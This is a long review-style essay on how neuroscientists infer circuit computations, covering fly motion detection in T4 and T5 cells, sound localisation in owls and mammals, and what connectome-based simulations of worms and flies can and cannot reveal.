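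The number of points needed to trace a shape rises steeply with the number of variables. Twenty points trace a ring fairly well, but the same spacing takes 400 points on a torus and 8,000 for three variables. A few dozen cells were enough to reveal the ring of head direction cells in rodents, but revealing the torus took recordings of hundreds of grid cells, and Gardner and colleagues expected to need even more to analyse several modules together.

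Evolved wiring is a less convincing explanation of why the solution exists. Whittington and Dorrell note that artificial networks trained to track position develop the same kind of attractor, so the task itself seems to lead to it. Fixed wiring does explain why the fly was so easy to study. Every fly has the same cell types in the same places, so laboratories could combine a recording from one animal with a perturbation in another and a wiring diagram from a third. Grid cells fit Behrens's list less well on this point, because Gardner and colleagues left open whether the cells' connections are built in or learned.

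A third reason, which may matter as much as the other two, is that researchers agreed beforehand on what the circuit had to compute, and they can measure the animal's actual direction or position with a camera. Whittington and Dorrell point out that vision and language lack such an exact description. Dopamine-based learning from reward also involves few variables and old, conserved brain structures, but modellers have to guess which states the animal distinguishes.

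So Behrens may be right that many circuits hold a few variables in specialised wiring. Eye position, balance and posture are obvious candidates. But for most circuits, researchers don't know which variable to look for, as they did with the fly's compass.

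## Different algorithms for the same task: motion detection and sound localisation

Knowing which variable a circuit computes does not tell us which algorithm it uses. A fly detects which way things move across its eye, and an owl works out which side a sound came from. Both can do this by comparing when a signal reaches two places, and theorists have proposed rival algorithms for each task. Researchers took decades to find out which ones flies and owls use, and they still disagree about how mammals locate sounds.

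### Two ways to detect motion

A single light receptor responds in the same way whichever direction a spot crosses it, so a motion detector needs at least two neighbouring receptors. It also needs to delay one signal and combine the two by something other than addition, because their total is the same for both directions. *How Flies See Motion* (Borst and Groschner, 2023) traces the first such model to Sigmund Exner in 1894.

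The best-known algorithm for motion detection is the correlator, which Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed in 1956 after studying how a tethered beetle turned as it walked on a ball. The correlator delays the left receptor's signal and multiplies it by the right receptor's current signal. It also delays the right receptor's signal and multiplies it by the left's current signal, then subtracts this second product from the first.

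Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed an alternative in 1965 to explain recordings from the rabbit's retina. In their model, a detector for rightward motion passes on A's signal unless delayed inhibition from B arrives at the same moment and blocks it.

Suppose each receptor signals 1 when the spot is on it and 0 otherwise. The spot takes one time step to move between them, and the delay also lasts one step.

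| Direction of the spot | Delayed A × B | Delayed B × A | Correlator's output | Veto model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (A, then B) | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 |
| Left (B, then A) | 0 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

In the correlator, when the spot moves right, A's delayed signal arrives at the same time as B's new one. In the veto model, A's signal gets through when the spot moves right because B has not been active yet. When the spot moves left, B's delayed inhibition arrives at the same time as A's signal and cancels it.

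A spot that took three steps to cross would produce no output from the correlator, because A's delayed signal would be gone before B responded. The correlator therefore responds most strongly to a certain speed. For moving stripes, that speed doubles if the spacing between them doubles. Flies' turning matched this odd prediction and many others, including some about optical illusions. According to Borst and Groschner, this agreement led to a strong belief that neurons in the fly must carry out the delay, the multiplication and the subtraction.

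But Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, point out that both models predict the same responses to smoothly moving stripes. To tell the models apart, an experimenter can flash a spot at A alone, at B alone, and then at both in sequence. In the half of the correlator that prefers rightward motion, either flash alone gives 0, but the rightward sequence gives 1, which is more than the sum. In the veto model, A alone gives 1 and B alone gives 0. The rightward sequence gives 1, which equals the sum, and the leftward sequence gives 0, which is less. The correlator enhances responses to motion in the preferred direction, while the veto model suppresses responses to motion in the opposite direction.

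### From a beetle to T4 and T5

In the 1970s, researchers identified large neurons in the fly, including H1, that respond much like the correlator's output after the subtraction. But each of these neurons collects signals from hundreds of columns, the repeating units of the fly's visual system, each serving one point in the scene. The fly must therefore detect motion at an earlier stage. Each column contains roughly a hundred types of cell, most of them too small to record from with the electrodes of the time, and the search for the cells that detect motion made little progress for decades.

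Genetic tools changed this by letting researchers cross two lines of fruit fly so that a single type of cell produced a calcium indicator or a protein that blocked its output. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) describes how these tools led researchers to two cell types, T4 and T5. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, which prefer upward, downward, forward and backward motion. None of their main input neurons prefers a direction, and flies with both types blocked no longer turn to follow a moving scene. Maisak and colleagues published the first recordings of these preferences in 2013, 57 years after Hassenstein and Reichardt's model. Electron microscopy later showed which cells connect to T4 and T5, and where on their dendrites.

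In *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly* (2016), Haag, Arenz and colleagues then tried the flash test on single T4 cells. They used a telescope to aim spots of light at individual columns and measured calcium in the cell. On the side of the receptive field where preferred motion enters, the response to a sequence in the preferred direction was larger than the sum of the responses to single flashes. On the other side, the response to a sequence in the opposite direction was smaller than the sum. Both effects appeared near the centre. The 2017 study found the same arrangement in all four subtypes of T4 and T5, although T5 cells needed larger spots to show clear enhancement.

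Each cell therefore seems to combine the two algorithms, multiplying a central signal by a delayed signal from one side and dividing the result by a delayed signal from the other. In simulations by Haag and colleagues, detectors with only one of these operations responded almost as strongly to the wrong direction as to the right one, while detectors with both hardly responded to the wrong direction. The subtraction happens later, when T4 and T5 cells with the opposite preferred direction drive neurons that inhibit the large neurons.

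### How a cell multiplies

T4 cells have no obvious part that multiplies signals. *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* (2018) proposed that they multiply by removing inhibition just as excitation arrives. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (Groschner, Malis and colleagues, 2022) tested this with electrodes in living flies.

A neuron called Mi9 is active in the dark and releases glutamate onto T4, which opens chloride channels in T4's membrane. Current leaks out through these channels, so excitation has little effect on T4's voltage. A bright edge moving in T4's preferred direction reaches Mi9's part of the visual field first and switches Mi9 off. The channels close, making the membrane less leaky, so excitation arriving from two other neurons, Mi1 and Tm3, has a larger effect on the voltage.

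To see why this resembles multiplication, suppose excitation pulls the voltage towards a level 50 millivolts above rest, while inhibition and the ordinary leak hold it at rest. If *e*, *i* and *l* measure how open each set of channels is, the voltage rises by

50*e* / (*e* + *i* + *l*)

With *e* = 1, *i* = 3 and *l* = 1, excitation raises the voltage by 10 millivolts. Removing the inhibition without excitation does nothing, because *e* is 0. Adding excitation and removing inhibition together raises the voltage by 25 millivolts, compared with 10 for the sum of the two separate effects. For motion in the opposite direction, slow inhibition from other neurons is already present when the excitation arrives, which increases *i* and so divides the response.

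Groschner and colleagues measured the electrical resistance of T4 cells as edges crossed their receptive fields. For bright edges moving in the preferred direction, the resistance rose to about 147 per cent of its starting value just before the voltage rose. It did not rise for the opposite direction or for dark edges. When they genetically removed the glutamate receptor from T4, the cells' resistance was constantly high and they became less selective for direction. Their response to motion 60 degrees away from the preferred direction was still 90 per cent of its maximum, compared with 73 per cent in normal cells. Flies without the receptor in T4 and T5 turned too much in response to bright edges but not dark ones, and failed to keep a dark bar in front of them.

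This experiment meets the requirement for a specific perturbation unusually well, because the researchers altered one proposed step and saw the expected change in both the cell and the behaviour. The account of T5 is less certain. Gruntman, Romani and Reiser (2019), in *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway*, recorded T5's voltage during many pairs of flashes and found suppression but no enhancement. A model with only fast excitation and slow, offset inhibition predicted T5's responses to moving stimuli.

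One explanation is that enhancement appears only when the cell converts its voltage into the calcium signal that Haag's group measured. Borst and colleagues considered this possible for both T4 and T5 in 2019. The resistance measurements have since identified a source of enhancement in T4's voltage. T5, however, receives excitation rather than inhibition on the side where preferred motion enters, so any enhancement in T5 needs a different mechanism.

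### Jeffress's delay lines

A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. This interaural time difference (ITD) is at most about 700 microseconds (millionths of a second) in people and much less in small animals. Many animals use it to judge a sound's horizontal direction.

In *A place theory of sound localization* (1948), Lloyd Jeffress suggested how neurons could measure such short times. In his model, fibres from the two ears run in opposite directions along a row of neurons, and each neuron fires most when spikes from both ears arrive together (coincidence detection). Suppose spikes from the left ear take 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 microseconds to reach five neurons, and spikes from the right ear take 400, 300, 200, 100 and 0. A sound straight ahead makes the middle neuron fire most. If the sound reaches the left ear 200 microseconds early, the fourth neuron fires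 most, because the left spike takes 300 microseconds to reach it, while the right spike starts 200 microseconds later and takes 100. Which neuron fires most therefore indicates the sound's direction.

Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found nearly this circuit in the barn owl, which can catch mice in complete darkness. In *A circuit for detection of interaural time differences in the brain stem of the barn owl* (1990), they described how fibres from the two ears enter opposite sides of the nucleus laminaris. Spikes arrived later the farther they travelled into it. The delays spanned about 160 microseconds, close to the range of ITDs that Carr and Konishi thought the owl could experience. Even when a sound reached both ears together, many neurons there received spikes from the two ears at different times. These neurons fired most when the ITD cancelled that difference. When the timing was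 wrong, they fired less than they did to sound in one ear alone.

This is strong evidence because Carr and Konishi measured the delays as well as the neurons' preferred ITDs. A map of preferred ITDs alone would not have shown how the owl produces the map.

### Opposed channels in mammals

Recordings suggested that mammals locate sounds differently, although many researchers had expected to find the same circuit. McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer, in *A neural code for low-frequency sound localization in mammals* (2001), recorded from the guinea pig's midbrain. Neurons that responded to lower tones responded most strongly at longer ITDs, typically about an eighth of the tone's cycle. For a tone of 250 cycles per second, that is 500 microseconds, which is longer than a guinea pig's head can produce.

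Such a neuron is poorly suited to marking one direction, because no natural sound would make it fire at its highest rate. But its firing rate changes steeply across the ITDs the animal experiences. McAlpine and colleagues proposed that the brain compares two broadly tuned channels, one on each side, that prefer sounds from opposite directions. If one channel fires at 50 + 0.1*t* spikes per second and the other at 50 − 0.1*t*, where *t* is the ITD in microseconds, an ITD of 200 gives rates of 70 and 30. The difference between the rates indicates the direction, so the brain would not need a separate neuron for each ITD.

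In *Precise inhibition is essential for microsecond interaural time difference coding* (2002), Brand, McAlpine, Grothe and colleagues concluded that precisely timed inhibition sets the long preferred ITDs by changing when excitation from one ear has its greatest effect. They recorded from the gerbil's medial superior olive, where signals from the two ears first meet in this pathway, and found that blocking inhibition with a drug shifted the neurons' preferred ITDs towards zero.

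### What remains in dispute

Researchers widely accept that barn owls have delay lines. Defenders of Jeffress's model in mammals relied mostly on work in cats, where Yin and Chan (1990) found signs of a map of preferred interaural time differences (ITDs) and later studies traced fibres that looked like delay lines. But Karino and colleagues (2011) re-examined such fibres and estimated delays that could not explain the ITDs that cats' neurons prefer.

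Later recordings have also cast doubt on the role of inhibition. Van der Heijden and colleagues (2013) recorded inside the gerbil's neurons and could largely predict their preferred ITDs by adding the responses to each ear, with little sign that timed inhibition mattered. Franken and colleagues (2015) reported that the delay arises partly within the coincidence detector, because its ion channels are still responding to earlier inputs when new ones arrive. Other experiments have supported a role for inhibition, so the source of the delay in mammals is unsettled.

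Harper and McAlpine (2004) calculated that the best code for interaural time differences (ITDs) depends on the size of the head and the pitch of the sound. Two opposed groups of neurons work better for small heads and low tones, while neurons with evenly spread preferred ITDs work better for larger heads or higher tones. This would explain why owls and gerbils use different codes. But Köppl and Carr (2008) found a map of ITDs in chickens, which have small heads and hear mostly low tones, so evolutionary history probably matters too.

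It is also unclear how the rest of the mammalian brain uses these neurons. Goodman, Benichoux and Brette (2013) found that comparing only the total activity of two channels discards information, and that a decoder using the differences between individual neurons works better with noise and unfamiliar sounds. This shows that the neurons carry the extra information, but not whether the animal uses it.

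Ihlefeld and colleagues (2019) tested the two models behaviourally. If the brain compares two firing rates, quiet sounds should seem closer to the middle, because lower rates differ by less. In the example above, halving the rates from 70 and 30 to 35 and 15 also halves the difference. In Jeffress's model, the same neuron should still fire most, so the sound should seem to come from the same place. People heard quiet sounds nearer the middle, which supports the opposed channels. The result is not decisive, because a brain with a Jeffress map might also favour the middle when the signal is weak.

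Behaviour alone could not reveal the fly's full mechanism for detecting motion. In Haag and colleagues' simulations, detectors with enhancement, suppression or both looked very different, but after the subtraction the large neurons' responses were much alike. Decades of experiments on turning flies could therefore support the correlator without revealing that T4 also suppresses the wrong direction, though they did rule out many other schemes, such as a detector whose output rises with speed alone. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, add that neither a circuit's task nor its wiring alone is enough to determine the mechanism. For T4 and the owl, researchers chose between the remaining candidates by measuring quantities on which the candidates differed, such as a cell's resistance or the arrival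 time of a spike. In mammals, researchers have measured preferred ITDs many times but have yet to agree on what produces the delay or how later neurons use the result.

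## Wiring diagrams, and simulations built on them

Researchers worked out how the fly tracks its heading and detects motion partly by tracing how its cells connect. A connectome maps these connections for every neuron in a piece of tissue. Since 2024, several groups have built simulations from fly connectomes, which is the most direct way to find out how much can be learned about what a circuit does from its wiring diagram.

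### How a connectome is made

The largest connectome by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord (the insect equivalent of a spinal cord) of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in *Cell* in September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, they cut the tissue into 66 pieces. For about a year, seven electron microscopes repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a very thin layer. Software traced each neuron through the images and marked the synapses. It sometimes merged two neurons or cut a branch short, and people spent the equivalent of 44 years correcting these errors. The map contains about 166,700 neurons, which fall into 11,710 types according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central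 nervous system*.

| Animal and tissue | Published | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | about 3,000 |
| Adult female fly, brain | 2024 | about 139,000 |
| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | about 160,000 |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | about 166,700 |

Even this map has gaps. A preprint of the study, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), reports that the software found 312 million contacts between neurons. Only 40.1 per cent of these were between two neurons that someone had checked. That is about 125 million, so the published figure of 124 million synapses probably counts only these. Roughly a fifth of the software's contacts were false, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones. These errors affect strong connections less,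 because strong connections consist of many synapses.

A connectome lists which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It doesn't give a synapse's strength or delay, or how much input a cell needs before it fires. It often doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, so researchers use the synapse's appearance to predict which chemical it releases. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that spread beyond the synapse and change how cells respond. And it records one animal's wiring at one moment, so it doesn't show how later learning would have changed that wiring.

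### Wiring rules in the mouse

A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped all of its wiring. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Before removing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a neuron responded to with which neurons it contacted.

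Ding and colleagues (2025) found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to form synapses with each other, both within and between layers of the cortex and between visual areas. This is partly because their fibres tend to run close together, but the tendency remained among pairs whose fibres passed near each other. Among those pairs, similarity in the features that two neurons preferred predicted a synapse, but similarity in the part of the visual field they responded to did not. Another MICrONS study, by Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, found that inhibitory neurons also connect selectively, with groups of them contacting particular types of excitatory cell.

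These statistical rules raise or lower the odds of a connection but don't specify which neuron connects to which, whereas the fly's wiring largely does. A preference for similar partners would also suit several computations, such as strengthening a weak signal, filling in a missing edge or holding an image in memory.

### The worm's wiring and the worm's signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best animal for comparing wiring with function, because its connectome was the first to be mapped and its nervous system is tiny. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated single neurons in the worm's head with a focused laser, one every 30 seconds, while imaging calcium in the rest. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, activating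 one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

A signal can travel from one neuron to another through several intermediate cells, so counting only the synapses between two neurons isn't a fair way to predict how one responds to the other. The researchers therefore simulated the whole network, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Measured responses tended to be larger in pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response. But the fit across all pairs was very poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair, the simulation scored below 0. Many directly connected neurons had no detectable effect on each other, and some neurons that were almost silent in the simulation responded strongly when measured.

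One possible reason is that the estimated strengths and signs were wrong. Randi and colleagues tested this by adjusting both to fit the recordings, without adding any connections to the map. The fit improved but stayed poor. They then tested mutant worms that cannot release certain chemicals, mostly short proteins called neuropeptides, which drift between cells outside the synapses. Signals in the mutants matched the wiring better than signals in normal worms did, so some of the missing signals travel by a route that no wiring diagram shows. Between some pairs of neurons, these signals arrived in less than a second.

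The mutants still matched the wiring badly, so chemicals of this kind explain only part of the gap. The simulation's simplifications probably explain some of the rest. The worms were also held still and were less active than normal, and their responses to the same stimulation varied from trial to trial. The experiment is strong evidence against inferring function directly from synapse counts, but weaker evidence about what a better model of the same wiring could do.

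In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) modelled 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. The connectome determined which connections existed, and recordings determined the signs and strengths of the chemical ones. The model switched between forward and backward states much as real worms do. However, the recordings contributed a good deal to this result, because they also supplied the activity of another 112 neurons that feed into the 15.

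### Different circuits, same rhythm

A model can reproduce an animal's activity and still have the wrong parameters, because many sets of parameters can produce the same activity. Biologists call this degeneracy. For example, if a neuron receives 50 spikes per second through a synapse of strength 0.4, its input is 20 units. It would receive the same input from 20 spikes per second through a synapse of strength 1.

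The standard example is a small circuit that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Three groups of neurons fire in turn, about once a second, and make the muscles contract in sequence. The wiring is well known and much the same in every animal. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified circuit with this wiring. They varied the electrical properties of the three kinds of cell and the strengths of the seven synapses between them. About 450,000 versions, or 2 per cent, produced a rhythm that matched recordings from lobsters. Some of these had very different parameters, and a synapse that was strong in one version could be weak or absent in another.

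The other 98 per cent came from the same diagram, and many of them produced a different rhythm or none, so the wiring alone didn't determine the output. Nor could the parameters be worked out from a correct output.

Real animals vary too. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) measured ion channels in the same identified neuron in different crabs and found two- to fourfold differences. Circuits that differ in this way can behave alike until something disturbs them. When Tang and colleagues (2012) warmed the circuits of several crabs, the rhythms sped up in much the same way at first, but at high temperatures they broke down differently from one crab to the next.

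In the crab, the cells fire in the same order from animal to animal, but the strengths of the synapses that produce this order can differ. Averaging those strengths over many animals could give values that don't work in any of them.

### One rule for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons of the female fly's brain using only the connectome and ignoring the differences between cells. The simulation did surprisingly well on some simple behaviours, even though the findings from the worm and the crab would lead us to expect such a simulation to fail.

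Every neuron in it follows the same two equations. With time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts, they are

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52))/20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5

Here *v* is the cell's voltage, which drifts back to −52 without input, and *g* is the input from its synapses, which fades within several milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45, and its voltage then returns to −52. When it fires, *g* in each target neuron immediately rises by 0.275 for every synapse connecting them if the firing neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory.

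A spike that arrives through 100 synapses adds 27.5 to *g*. The voltage then rises by about 4.3 millivolts over the next 9 milliseconds, less than the 7 millivolts required for the cell to fire. Two such spikes within 5 milliseconds would make it fire. The researchers adjusted only one number, the 0.275 added to *g* per synapse. They took the other constants from earlier work on flies and used the same ones for every cell.

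To simulate a taste of sugar, the researchers made the model fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire and followed the activity to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the real wiring, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's particular wiring.

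They then used light to activate 106 types of cell in the feeding region of living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

Press reports have quoted accuracies of 91 and 95 per cent for this model. The 95 per cent comes from the table, where 101 of the 106 predictions were right. But most cell types have no effect on the proboscis, so always answering "no" would have been right 87 per cent of the time. A better measure of the model's success is that it found 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect. The 91 per cent covers all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, including these 106. Accuracy on the other 58 was 84 per cent. All these figures are for predictions, mostly yes-or-no, about which cells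 respond or matter in feeding and grooming. They don't measure how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

Some of the correct predictions were not obvious. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong. Experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons form similar numbers of synapses (103 and 78) with the same cell. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate it strongly, and imaging confirmed this. In the model, the other group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, but nobody has yet tested this in a fly.

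The model's failures follow from what it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom is inhibitory and probably works by silencing another inhibitory cell. Neurons in the model never fire without input, so there is nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Removing an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides made flies behave as if the cell had been silenced, so Usnea probably signals partly outside its synapses, like the neurons in the worm.

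This crude model succeeded where the worm's failed because its tests were easier. They mostly checked whether a cell would respond at all, along short paths from sense organ to muscle, while the worm study compared the sizes of responses across most of the head. Shiu and colleagues themselves did not trust the model's firing rates.

### Training the unknown parameters

Another way to fill in missing values is to choose ones that let the circuit do its job. Lappalainen and colleagues did this for the fly's visual system. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share the same properties, and synapse counts determine the relative strengths of connections between any two types. That leaves 734 unknown values: a resting voltage and a response speed for each type, and the strength of a single synapse for each connected pair of types.

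The researchers showed the model clips from an animated film and adjusted the 734 numbers to reduce its errors in estimating how each part of the picture was moving. A small decoding network turned the model's activity into these estimates. It received only one moment of activity at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The researchers used no recordings from flies. They trained 50 models from different starting values and compared the ten that performed best with results from 26 published studies.

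Going by the middle value across these ten, the models correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 types where experimenters know the answer. They also predicted that T4 and T5 detect motion and that the cells feeding them don't. One clear mistake was Tm4, an input to T5, which brightened when it should have dimmed. The researchers then took away parts of the information:

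| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Whether T4 and T5 prefer a direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Full wiring, random values, no training | accurate | poor | poor |
| Training, cell-by-cell wiring and signs, no synapse counts | accurate | accurate | poor |
| Training, only which types connect | poor | poor | poor |

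Light or dark preference seems to depend mainly on the signs of the connections. Motion detection also needs suitable timing, which the map doesn't contain and the model has to learn through training. The predictions also depended on knowing the cell types. When the researchers gave all excitatory types one set of properties and all inhibitory types another, the predictions were as bad as with random values.

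However, the 50 trained models fell into three groups according to the behaviour of T4c, a subtype that prefers upward motion in real flies. In one group T4c preferred upward motion, in another downward, and in the third it had no preference. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The group that matched real flies did best, but the differences were so small that choosing by performance alone would be risky. In the group where T4c preferred downward motion, two of T4's inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. A recording from T4c, Mi4 or Mi9 would therefore be enough to reject that group. Helping experimenters find the most informative measurement is a good use for such a model.

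Correct responses also don't show that the mechanism is correct. The model correctly predicts T4's preferred direction, but it only adds its inputs, so it cannot include the multiplying step that Groschner and colleagues found in T4's computation of direction. It detects motion mostly through delayed inhibition.

Lappalainen and colleagues also asked when the approach should work elsewhere. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies using only the knowledge of which neurons were connected. The correlation between neural activity in the copies and the originals was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when four fifths did, because a network with fewer connections has fewer ways to do the task. When they also used rough estimates of connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in every case. Real brains are sparsely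 wired, which is encouraging, but researchers must still know what task the circuit performs.

### Predicting function from wiring alone

In motion vision and the fly's compass, physiologists knew what the cells did before anyone had the full wiring. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, attempted a harder test with three closely related types of neuron, called Dm3, whose visual responses nobody had reported. Experimenters had recorded visual responses from fewer than a fifth of the more than 200 types that lie entirely within the fly's visual system.

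Their main input comes from Tm1 cells, each of which responds to about one point in the fly's view. For each Dm3 cell, he mapped the points its Tm1 inputs respond to and the number of synapses from each input. The maps were narrow strips, typically about four times as long as wide, and they ran in a different direction for each of the three types. If a Dm3 cell adds up its inputs, it should respond best to a dark bar along its strip. Hubel and Wiesel had used the same reasoning for simple cells in the cat, but they started from recordings and guessed at the wiring.

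The connections among these cells supported the idea. Dm3 cells are probably inhibitory, and they mostly contact cells whose strips run in other directions, including three TmY types that Seung also expects to signal orientation. Inhibition between cells that prefer different orientations would sharpen each cell's response to its own, as theorists had proposed decades earlier for the visual cortex.

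The prediction can be tested with a bar turned across the strip, which should produce a clearly weaker response. If it doesn't, something other than the number of synapses controls these cells. Seung was also working in an especially favourable part of the brain, because a neuron's position among the columns of the fly's visual system indicates what it sees. Deeper in the brain, nobody could draw such a map without first knowing what the inputs represent.

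### Measuring what the wiring can do

A connectome shows the routes by which neurons could affect one another. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how strongly neurons do affect one another, and calls the result an effectome.

The difficulty is that two neurons may be active together because a third neuron, which nobody is recording, drives both. Their solution is to stimulate neuron X with a laser that flickers at random. The flicker has nothing to do with the hidden neuron, so any link between the laser and neuron Y must come from X. The effect of X on Y is then

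β = cov(*L*, *Y*) / cov(*L*, *X*)

where cov measures how far two signals vary together and *L* is the laser's brightness. If a laser pulse raises X's firing by 10 spikes per second on average and Y's by 2, then β is 0.2. If Y doesn't change, β is zero, however closely X and Y follow each other the rest of the time. Economists use the same method, called instrumental variables, when they cannot run a controlled experiment. It fails if the light also reaches other neurons that affect Y.

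For a whole fly brain this would mean estimating more than ten billion possible effects, which would take far too much data. But only about 0.01 per cent of pairs of neurons in the fly form a synapse, so the researchers used the connectome as a starting guess. They assumed that the effect of each connection is roughly proportional to its number of synapses, and that effects are near zero where there are no synapses. They then corrected this guess with data. In simulations, this method cut the error at least tenfold.

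Pospisil and colleagues' method uses the wiring as a guide that enough data can override. It can therefore find an effect between neurons that share no synapse, and such effects do occur in the worm. But so far they have tested it only on simulated flies, in which the wiring was a good guide by design. The method also treats effects as fixed and additive, whereas the effect of one neuron on another may depend on whether the fly is hungry, walking or asleep. Their analysis of the wiring suggests that many small circuits operate largely independently, so experimenters could measure one at a time.

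### The simulated flies of 2026

In March 2026 the Californian company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours. AboutPharma's *Intelligenza artificiale, Eon Systems simula il cervello di una mosca* described it as a true copy of a fly's neural activity. It also lists the components: the brain model by Shiu (who now works at Eon), the simulated fly body NeuroMechFly, and a separate study of how flies coordinate their limbs when grooming.

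Those components don't amount to a copy of a fly's activity. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts were measured. The rest is predictions from other models or single values applied to the whole brain. The circuits that move a fly's legs are mostly in the nerve cord, which the brain map behind Shiu's model doesn't include, so the details of how the virtual fly places its feet must come from engineering or from other data, however lifelike they look. The link from sugar to the proboscis has much better support, because Shiu and colleagues tested it in living flies.

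The male fly's connectome includes the nerve cord, and within days of its release in September people had connected it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code behind several of these demonstrations and found that most do not form a working loop from senses to movement. The creator of the fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said that it had been trained heavily on one song and could not play others, so it makes little use of what it sees. Other projects place a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or change its connections by training. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in those cases. He still welcomes the public interest and expects some real science may come of it.

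Stonkfly, a program that uses a simulated fly brain to propose bitcoin trades, illustrates the problem. It shows a price chart to the simulated fly's light receptors, according to OKDIARIO's *Un ingeniero conecta un cerebro de mosca de 166.700 neuronas a Coinbase* (2026). The program proposes to buy if a certain neuron on the right side of the brain fires at least two spikes per second more than its partner on the left and another type of neuron fires at least once. It proposes to sell if the difference is reversed. Alex Wormuth, who wrote the program, says he designed this rule and did not discover any "buy neurons". A person therefore gave the simulated activity its meaning, as with a decoder fitted to recordings.

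Lifelike behaviour in a simulation proves little about the wiring it is built on. The best demonstration is *The digital sphinx* (2026), in which John Tuthill and three colleagues built a deliberately absurd model that they call "biologically meaningless". They connected the wiring of a roundworm to the simulated body of a fly, and trained an artificial network to translate signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for using six of them, and the trained network must have learned to produce the walking itself.

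Anyone who claims that a connectome drives a simulated animal can run a similar check by shuffling the wiring or swapping in another animal's, retraining whatever they trained before, and seeing whether the behaviour persists. Shiu's model passed the simpler version of this test for feeding, because shuffling the connections stopped it from working. The same question applies to a fly model with a body that researchers at the Janelia Research Campus showed in November 2026. The model has not yet been peer reviewed.

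### Building a brain from the bottom up

In October 2025 the neuroscientists Edward Boyden and Konrad Körding argued for studying whole brains from the bottom up, by measuring the parts of an entire nervous system and how they affect one another, then building a simulation from the results. They and others had earlier proposed doing this for the roundworm (Haspel et al., 2023). Experimenters can already use light to record and control the worm's neurons one by one, and they can pool results from many worms because each has nearly the same cells. With hundreds of thousands of such experiments, machine learning could estimate how each neuron's output depends on its inputs.

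A good argument for covering the whole brain is that a neuron's activity depends on signals from many other places, and a researcher who records only one area has to guess at the rest. Degeneracy is another reason to measure the parts, since matching a lobster's output would not reveal which of 450,000 parameter sets it uses. But the plan looks harder than the worm's small size suggests, because many of the responses that Randi and colleagues measured in the worm varied between trials and between animals. A simulation would need to include whatever state causes that variation.

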